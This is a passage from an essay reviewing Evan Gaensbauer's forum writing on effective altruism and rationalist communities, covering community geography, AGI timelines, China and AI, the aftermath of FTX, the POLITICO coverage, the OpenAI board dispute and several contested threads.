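Gaensbauer's solution adapted an essay by Benquo, another writer in the community, who had argued that people who recruit others to the Bay Area owe them support once they arrive. Gaensbauer extended this to the whole world and argued that a capital city that takes people from the provinces should help the provinces in return, so the community ought to build "global infrastructure" for its local groups. They hoped to start a volunteer organization modelled on the Local Effective Altruism Network, which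 advised new effective altruism groups and gave them materials.

Much of the practical advice is in the comments. Gaensbauer had polled members in Vancouver on when they were free and what they wanted to do, then matched people whose answers agreed. This produced several small meetups at once instead of one general social event. Members also advertised rooms to one another on the group's Facebook page. Gaensbauer reported that the number of shared houses had grown from one to three in eight months, but elsewhere in the thread said it had grown from two to four in six months. Nobody tested whether the same methods would work in another city.

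The post reached more people than most of Gaensbauer's writing. The 2018 and 2019 editions of the *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which assessed the field's research and organizations for donors, both linked to it. Those reviews scored 190 and 130 on LessWrong. The links brought the post's argument about geography to donors, though they are not endorsements. Two 2020 discussions about where the rationality community should live also linked to it.

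### What had changed by 2022

In July 2022, after noticing new upvotes on the old post, Gaensbauer published a follow-up, *Changes in Community Dynamics*, which scored 21. They had changed their mind about much of the original. They had not organized a rationality group for some years and offered most of the new post as impressions. It also wrongly attributes the remark about aggressive recruitment to Mowshowitz, when one of his commenters had made it.

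Gaensbauer now thought that effective altruism was driving most of the migration. The movement was larger than the rationality community, grew faster, and brought people to the Bay Area from all over the world, whereas rationalists had mostly moved from other American cities. Longtermism had brought the two communities closer by giving effective altruists more reason to prioritize the risks of advanced AI.

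AI also seemed more urgent, which had changed the argument about where people should live. Gaensbauer still thought spreading out would be better in theory. But companies in the Bay Area were developing much of the most advanced AI, and a major reorganization would take effort away from alignment. Gaensbauer sensed that more and more people in both communities accepted this, and that resentment of Berkeley had faded. Gaensbauer leaned the same way, though with less confidence than many others.

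They still worried about the supply of organizers. On its Community Building Grants page, CEA told applicants that many former grantees went on to jobs at other effective altruist organizations, in effect presenting those jobs as a benefit of running a local group. That is reasonable to tell an ambitious applicant, but it leaves the group looking for a new leader every few years. CEA had also spent over a year trying to make city and national groups more durable, and Gaensbauer thought it was too early to judge the results.

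A reader in Philadelphia had once believed that some people should refuse to move, so that ambitious newcomers elsewhere would have someone to work with. The reader was now less sure, because too many people at local meetups had no interest in projects, and wondered whether staying had helped anyone.

The follow-up does not mention the pandemic's recent effect on Berkeley. According to *reflections on lockdown, two years out*, the city's rationalist community "died, and stayed dead for more than a year". Three quarters of its group houses closed permanently in 2020, and its community centre ceased to exist. The hub did fail for a time, but the cause was unrelated to exhausted local groups. This is better evidence of the risk of relying on one city than the collapse Gaensbauer imagined in 2018.

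### Timelines without numbers

Gaensbauer had been puzzled a few months earlier by the urgency they described in July. In *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, published on 19 April 2022, they observed that several hundred longtermists seemed to have become convinced that smarter-than-human AI would arrive much sooner than expected. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Gaensbauer had read dozens of these opinions, but almost none gave a figure, so people who were open to the idea and wanted to help could not tell whether to expect such AI in two years or twenty.

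The question scored 41 on the EA Forum and 22 on LessWrong. One respondent collected published forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, while his colleague Demis Hassabis expected it in 10 to 20 years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 25% chance of world-transforming AI by 2040. On LessWrong, one person had heard median estimates as short as 7 years, while another thought slow progress in computer chips ruled out self-improving AI for at least 15 years.

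Some of this spread came from people forecasting different events. One commenter thought the main disagreement was about what would happen after AI matched people at individual tasks, such as how long it would take to build self-replicating factories or to double the world's output in a year.

Gaensbauer asked in a reply whether the hundreds of alarmed longtermists had the same numbers in mind as the forecasts, which came from well-known experts and prediction sites. At least one of the forecasts has since been clearly tested. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance, and Christiano less than 8%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the alarmed longtermists had good reason to worry, even if they seldom gave numbers.

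### China and the general public

In April 2023 Gaensbauer turned to people much further from Berkeley, in a post on Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and long-time effective altruist. The post, which scored 25, collected the most useful of more than a dozen comments Miller had made about China and AI over the previous year. Gaensbauer framed the comments as addressing a neglected part of alignment: even if engineers could make an AI follow human values, someone would still have to decide whose values it should follow.

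Miller doubted that alignment was solvable even in principle, because people, companies and countries have deeply conflicting interests. He also thought it dangerous to assume otherwise, because Chinese leaders might conclude that clever Americans were handling the problem and that China could copy the answer later. He questioned the common claim that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down. Having taught online for a Chinese university, he thought academics there could discuss the risks of AI more freely than Westerners supposed. Replying to Gaensbauer, he stressed that he was not an expert on China and invited corrections from people who knew more.

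The post is mainly one man's opinions, and his teaching experience is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would respond to an American slowdown. Gaensbauer's broader point, that the field was poorly prepared to work across the two cultures, has better support. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* described online forums populated mostly by expatriates and people outside China, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. It reported only one known group in China doing technical alignment work. The group's founder was paying for everything personally and had been unable to navigate Western non-profit funding. In China the people were in place but the money did not reach them, the reverse of the problem in Seattle.

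Gaensbauer's *Public Cognitive Dissonance About Existential Risk Is Terrifying* followed on 22 August 2023, scored 20 and drew two comments. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) reported that a third of people surveyed in the United States expected the world to end in their lifetimes, from any cause.

Warnings that AI could cause extinction have not led many people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages with 1,063 participants and found that those about existential risk mobilized people least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. Existential risk persuaded some rationalists to move from Melbourne to Berkeley, but they had already chosen to spend their time on such questions. Recruiters who want to reach anyone else will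 probably need to start with something more closely connected to people's own lives.

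## Leadership, criticism and reputation, 2022 to 2025

In July 2022, while FTX was still one of the movement's largest donors, Gaensbauer published four EA Forum posts about how effective altruists criticize and describe their movement. None scored above 10. After FTX collapsed that November, he wrote more about who had led the movement and who should have stopped them.

### Criticism and vocabulary before FTX

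Gaensbauer (2022) wrote *(Self-)Criticism Doesn't Solve Problems. We Do* while a contest was offering cash prizes for the best criticisms of effective altruism. He approved of the contest, but thought that each additional essay was worth less than the last and that self-criticism had become "excessive".

Gaensbauer argued that outsiders had attacked the movement for a decade and changed almost nothing, and that they rarely had a good answer when effective altruists asked what to do differently. In Gaensbauer's view, only people inside the movement, who knew its methods or one of its causes well, had ever put changes into practice, so members should spend more of their time proposing solutions. Gaensbauer joked that if the self-criticism went on, MacAskill would spend two years on a book about how not to become a supervillain by mistake.

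The advice to propose solutions is good, and Gaensbauer had followed it in 2018, when their complaint about EA Funds came with four recommendations. But the failure of outside critics is weak evidence that insiders criticize too much, since it could equally mean that members ignored sound advice. One reader, Jelle Donders, doubted that there was too much criticism, because a group needs plenty of ideas about which direction to take before it picks the best one and changes course. The joke also looks worse now that FTX's founder has gone to prison for fraud.

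Others in the movement argued both sides of this. *Criticism is sanctified in EA* supports Gaensbauer, arguing that criticism is emotionally taxing and that answering it can feel like important work when it often isn't. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* argues that the movement welcomes certain criticisms and resists others, and asks why some critics inside it have to use pseudonyms. These views are compatible, because a contest can attract too many essays on comfortable subjects and too few on awkward ones. Gaensbauer's post considers only the total number of essays.

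In *What Does It Mean to Be "Aligned" with Effective Altruism, Anyway?* (15 July), Gaensbauer counted 440 forum posts that used the phrase "EA-aligned" and noted that nobody calls themselves "feminist-aligned" or "vegan-aligned". They saw a reason for the phrase, since effective altruism expects people to share a scientific way of thinking as well as some moral values. But newcomers became visibly uncomfortable when Gaensbauer casually asked if they were aligned. Some people thought it meant accepting longtermism, donating a fixed share of their income or giving up meat. Staff might worry that their organization would lose donations if it did not seem aligned enough.

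Gaensbauer had switched to the terms "participants in EA" and "EA-affiliated" because people can point to concrete evidence that they take part, such as a donation or a career choice. BERI's director had preferred "EA friendly" for similar reasons.

Nobody commented on the post, but three months later, in *Is "EA aligned" a useful phrase?*, Young (2022) reported on a poll about the same phrase. Most respondents found it a useful shorthand for shared norms. Those who joined in fewer social activities, or cared less about existential risk, were much more likely to feel they did not quite belong. Only 63 people had voted when Young wrote, so the result is tentative, but it suggests the phrase is most useful to people already at the centre of the movement.

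*What actually is “value-alignment”?* goes further than Gaensbauer, arguing that the related term "value-alignment" hides an orthodoxy. If so, a new phrase would not help much, because funders and employers could still favour people with orthodox views.

The third post, on 26 July, opened the series that was supposed to correct the movement's image permanently. Two days later Gaensbauer published the fourth, a case study about Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with effective altruists and rationalists. Alexander had written a post against a certain style of self-criticism, using an essay by Remmelt, a member of the movement, as his example. He worried about doing this to a private person in front of some 50,000 readers. Gaensbauer thought Alexander could have put the part about Remmelt on the EA Forum instead.

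The post drew over 600 comments, many of them about whether effective altruism was purely utilitarian or resembled a religion. Some readers asked whether it was compatible with religion, although Effective Altruism for Christians already had at least 500 members and a Facebook group for Buddhists had almost 400. Gaensbauer wanted effective altruists to spend less time on criticism of criticism and more on facts that anyone could check. Gaensbauer also wanted them to hold these arguments on the forum, where people who knew the facts could correct mistakes.

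One commenter strongly disagreed and said the movement's mistake was leaving hostile articles unanswered. The commenter argued that someone who read that effective altruism was a cult or a front for billionaires, and then found only cheerful introductions that ignored the charge, would tend to believe it. Gaensbauer agreed about news articles but said their own point was about members' blogs and social media. Gaensbauer also admitted to writing in a hurry and expected the overall effect of Alexander's post to be close to neutral. Remmelt had taken the post well, and Alexander had featured his reply. The case study therefore shows very little harm, though the suggestion about where to argue still makes sense.

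Gaensbauer wrote all four posts out of frustration, because he thought effective altruists argued constantly about their movement but seldom reached a decision or cleared up a misunderstanding.

### Who led the movement

In a quick take posted on 24 January 2023, Gaensbauer responded to a long-standing complaint that CEA denied being the government of effective altruism while behaving like one. Gaensbauer compared CEA to the police and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures to the government, and dated that government to about 2014 to 2020. Gaensbauer wrote that FTX's rise and then its fall had changed the situation, and that none of the three could now govern, whether or not anyone wanted them to. Nobody had prepared a plan for a leadership crisis, so in Gaensbauer's view the people who remained would have to rely on one another.

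The comparison fits the 2018 dispute, in which Beckstead put Open Philanthropy's work first. It fits less well otherwise, because a funder can stop paying people but cannot make them obey. The claim that nobody could fill the role also looks wrong now, at least for funding, because the movement went back to depending on Good Ventures.

In June 2023, Gaensbauer took back much of a suggestion they had made the day before, that Moskovitz copy "Dark Brandon", an internet meme that portrayed President Biden as a menacing hero. Gaensbauer reasoned that Moskovitz was a private man with few enemies, which gave the movement fewer enemies too. If his company Asana went bankrupt, it would hurt effective altruism far less than FTX had. This quick take scored 1, but the reasoning is good. A movement that depends on one rich donor is safer if the public does not treat that donor as its face, though it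 still needs the money.

Gaensbauer had also looked at who sat on the movement's boards. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written in June 2022 that he was on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's, which Gaensbauer thought was too many for one person. In another quick take, Gaensbauer named the directors who oversaw CEA from 2016 to 2020, when CEA acknowledges it had its longest continuous pattern of mistakes.

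The first version of that list wrongly included Karnofsky and described the board as that of CEA's British entity. Gaensbauer had promised to check the facts with CEA, and when a staff member corrected the list, they apologized and replaced Karnofsky with Toby Ord. The corrected list names Beckstead, Ord and MacAskill, but still mistakenly introduces them as "two of the only three members".

The error mattered because Karnofsky's presence would have tied CEA's board closely to Open Philanthropy. Beckstead also worked there, so some overlap existed anyway. But a list of directors doesn't show what they knew about CEA's mistakes or whether they tried to correct them.

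### Whistleblowers and survival

On 15 January 2023 Gaensbauer wrote that the movement had not taken many whistleblowers seriously enough, and that if it had, it might have prevented some of its recent troubles or resolved them much sooner. As an example, Gaensbauer wanted people to revisit Simon Knutsson's 2019 review of problems in effective altruism and related research communities, which was based on his experience of working in the field.

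Chana Messinger asked for something more concrete. She doubted that ignored whistleblowers explained what had gone wrong but thought something similar might. Gaensbauer did not answer her in the thread. A month later they linked to a follow-up by Knutsson and said they would probably write a proper summary, but their forum posts over the next two years include no such summary.

Messinger's request was the right one. To show that listening would have helped, Gaensbauer needed to name a warning, say who received it and explain what that person could have done. He did not connect Knutsson's review to FTX, though the review may deserve more attention for other reasons.

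Gaensbauer had been more confident on 11 January, predicting that effective altruism would change in ways nobody could foresee but would not die, since socialism, communism and fascism had all made comebacks despite their histories. Another user, niplav, replied that small and young movements probably die more easily, as species with few members do, but had looked for a study of this and found none. Effective altruism also appeals to a narrower type of person than those ideologies, and depends more on the intellectual fashions of its time.

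Gaensbauer has been right about the movement's survival so far, as it was still holding conferences in 2025, including the one in Vancouver. The comparison was still poor, because effective altruism has neither the millions of followers nor the control of whole states that the other movements had. niplav also worried that effective altruism might survive in name only, or stagnate like general semantics, a twentieth-century programme for improving how people think and use language. Conference attendance doesn't show whether either has happened.

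### Washington and OpenAI

In late 2023, journalists began writing about effective altruism as a political force in AI. Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for POLITICO, published a series on the influence of Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded in Washington. On its technology podcast, POLITICO has described effective altruists as "pouring millions of dollars into Washington" to influence the debate.

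Gaensbauer's *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism* (2024) linked to a list of this coverage on 21 January. The list contains eleven POLITICO articles, seven of them by Bordelon, and eight pieces from other outlets that he had cited.

A reader called gergo asked what the list was for. To gergo, POLITICO seemed to be writing in bad faith, and a bare list of critical articles, with guesses about what the reporter would do next, might make the movement look like a conspiracy. NicholasKross thought the only legitimate reason for such a list was to prepare a response. Gaensbauer answered that effective altruists should know how POLITICO portrayed them because policymakers read it. Gaensbauer was also considering a reply to Bordelon and wanted to help others who might write one. Reporters who believed in a conspiracy would do so with or without the list,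 Gaensbauer argued, and some had called the EA Forum secret even though anyone can read it.

Gaensbauer did not think Bordelon was especially hostile. In his view, Bordelon tended to investigate one lobby thoroughly and then move on to the next, and Bordelon's reports on effective altruism seemed no more critical than his others. The catalogue supports this, since it includes his article about congressional staff paid for by companies such as Google and Microsoft.

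The list gathers allegations without testing them. It states that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of both AI safety and effective altruism. The dispute was over whether this money bought improper influence, and for whom. Some of the criticism came from within AI safety. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, complained that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for one because they feared losing influence with AI companies. Her charge is more specific than the allegation of conspiracy and easier to check, because grant records would show whether such campaigns got money.

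Three days before the catalogue, Gaensbauer asked what evidence there was that effective altruist interests were behind the removal of Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. The company's board had dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within a week. Roberts (2023), in Fortune, quoted one reaction that raised the possibility of an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow AI down). Roberts expected the affair to make effective altruism even less popular.

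Four OpenAI directors had voted to remove Sam Altman. Helen Toner, who had once helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, and Tasha McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. The other two were Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Gaensbauer thought it obvious that Toner and McCauley's views on AI risk had influenced their choices. Many people also suspected that the directors had acted on the wishes of other prominent effective altruists.

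Gaensbauer had found two accounts that disputed it. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that D'Angelo had close professional ties to Moskovitz but no substantial public connection to the movement, and that a researcher like Sutskever could fear AI without having learned to from effective altruists. An anonymous defender of the board argued that the directors had acted on their own judgment. Gaensbauer found this simpler explanation more plausible than the conspiracy theories, but was wary of it because it was comforting and still had "major holes".

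The question scored 8 and received only one answer, a good one. Gaensbauer also posted the question on LessWrong, where nobody commented. The respondent cited later reports in several newspapers and the New Yorker that Sutskever and other executives had told the board Altman often lied, and that Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board on the pretext of a paper she co-wrote that criticized OpenAI. He had allegedly told other directors, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner to go. The respondent knew of almost no evidence that effective altruism or AI safety had motivated the dismissal, apart from who was on the board.

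This agrees with the directors' statement that weekend, which blamed Altman's lack of transparency with them. A director with no interest in AI risk could easily object to a chief executive who misleads the board. Effective altruism probably influenced who held the board seats, and may have made Toner and McCauley more willing to risk the company's future. Neither is evidence that anyone outside the board gave the directors instructions.

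### The Thorstad link post

David Thorstad, a philosophy professor, writes the blog Reflective Altruism to use academic research to improve the effective altruism movement (Thorstad, 2024, *Blog update*). One of his series concerns "human biodiversity", its supporters' name for claims about inherited differences between races in traits such as intelligence. On 3 November 2024, Gaensbauer linked to an instalment on Scott Alexander's engagement with these ideas, and in his summary called them a modern version of "so-called race science" (Gaensbauer, 2024, *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)*).

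Readers downvoted the link to −8 on the EA Forum and −13 on LessWrong. One objected that posting it did more than Alexander had to associate effective altruism with the subject. Another, Kaspar Brandner, complained that Thorstad pointed to socially unacceptable statements without arguing that they were false.

The most useful exchange was about Thorstad's quotation from an old list of people Alexander would appoint if he became president. Thorstad had found some of the choices troubling. A commenter called AnonymousTurtle checked the original and found a comic post that put Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, in charge of the Treasury. David Mathers, who had stopped enjoying Alexander's writing because of Alexander's views on race, at first defended Thorstad's reading. He later partly accepted that the list was a joke, but still thought the names matched Alexander's leanings.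 Mathers also suggested that many of Alexander's defenders thought he had reached his views by honest inquiry, and that they would not condemn him even if he was wrong.

Gaensbauer added a long comment on 20 December, after more downvotes. They explained that someone in a private group had asked for the link to be posted on the forum but did not want to post it themselves. Gaensbauer said they had volunteered, written the summary and tagged Alexander so he would see it, not to call him out. Gaensbauer suspected that some people had downvoted the post to protect the movement's image, or because those people considered race science a real science. They thought these were bad reasons, and that burying a post can draw more attention to it.

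But Gaensbauer also suggested some better reasons for the votes. He said Thorstad had taken a joke seriously, had not focused on the main disagreements, and had done too little to distinguish Alexander's many readers from the few who loudly favoured these ideas. He added that some people might think it unethical to bring up old invasions of Alexander's privacy. Gaensbauer credited the point about readers to Mathers's most upvoted comment, but in it Mathers mainly argued that people were too quick to call a newspaper article about Alexander a smear.

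Gaensbauer's strongest objection was to Thorstad's emphasis. Thorstad had repeatedly called the views "unsavoury", as though they were merely distasteful. Gaensbauer thought the association with bigotry mattered much less than the danger that some effective altruists would accept dehumanizing beliefs on the basis of junk science. He was right about this, and his point also answers people who wanted the subject kept off the forum, since silence might protect the movement's reputation but would not change anyone's mind.

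Thorstad's own update on his blog scored 98 that December, so the votes do not show that effective altruists refused to hear from him. Voters may have disliked this article, its subject or the way Gaensbauer presented it. The thread still did roughly what Gaensbauer had hoped for in 2022, because a reader checked a quotation against its source and someone on the other side partly changed his mind.

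### A reply to someone who left

In October 2024 Telleen-Lawton and his friend Elizabeth, a blogger, published a podcast episode in which each tried to win the other over. Telleen-Lawton (2024) explains in *EA: Renaissance or Diaspora?* that he had stayed in the effective altruism movement, while Elizabeth had quit earlier that year because she felt that nobody listened to her warnings. She regretted having promoted the movement, was troubled by how heavily it recruited students, and said she had partly been "a naive idiot".

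Gaensbauer replied after listening to only a few minutes, arguing that Elizabeth was being too hard on herself. He said that if she had been a naive idiot, so had hundreds of her friends who were or had been effective altruists. The label would also apply to Dave Banerjee, a former president of Columbia University's student group who had reached similar conclusions about student recruitment while still at university, and perhaps most of all to Scott Alexander, who had defended the movement a year before and probably still drew more people into it than almost any other writer. Gaensbauer argued that she should tell them so if she believed it, and stop saying it about herself if she thought it false or unkind.

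Many readers took this as a long insult and downvoted it. Gaensbauer added a clarification saying they would have downvoted it too. They had meant to reject the label for everybody, including themselves.

The argument is fair as consolation, but it does not address Elizabeth's main complaint. She had gone on to say that if people excused the movement because she should have been less naive, that was "pretty bad for the movement". Her point was that people should be able to take a group devoted to evidence at its word. Gaensbauer suspected a deeper disagreement that neither friend had yet identified, but did not claim to know what it was.

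The friends continued with some funding from the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the EA Funds. In *Can we rescue Effective Altruism?* (2025), Elizabeth introduced a second episode, in which Telleen-Lawton began to explain how the movement might be saved.

Gaensbauer's position lay between theirs. Gaensbauer had also thought about quitting, and in the reply they expected that more students would join over the next year or two, help recruit others, and leave ashamed of having done so. That worry fits their decision the year before to stop organizing groups but stay in the movement for the good they still saw in it.
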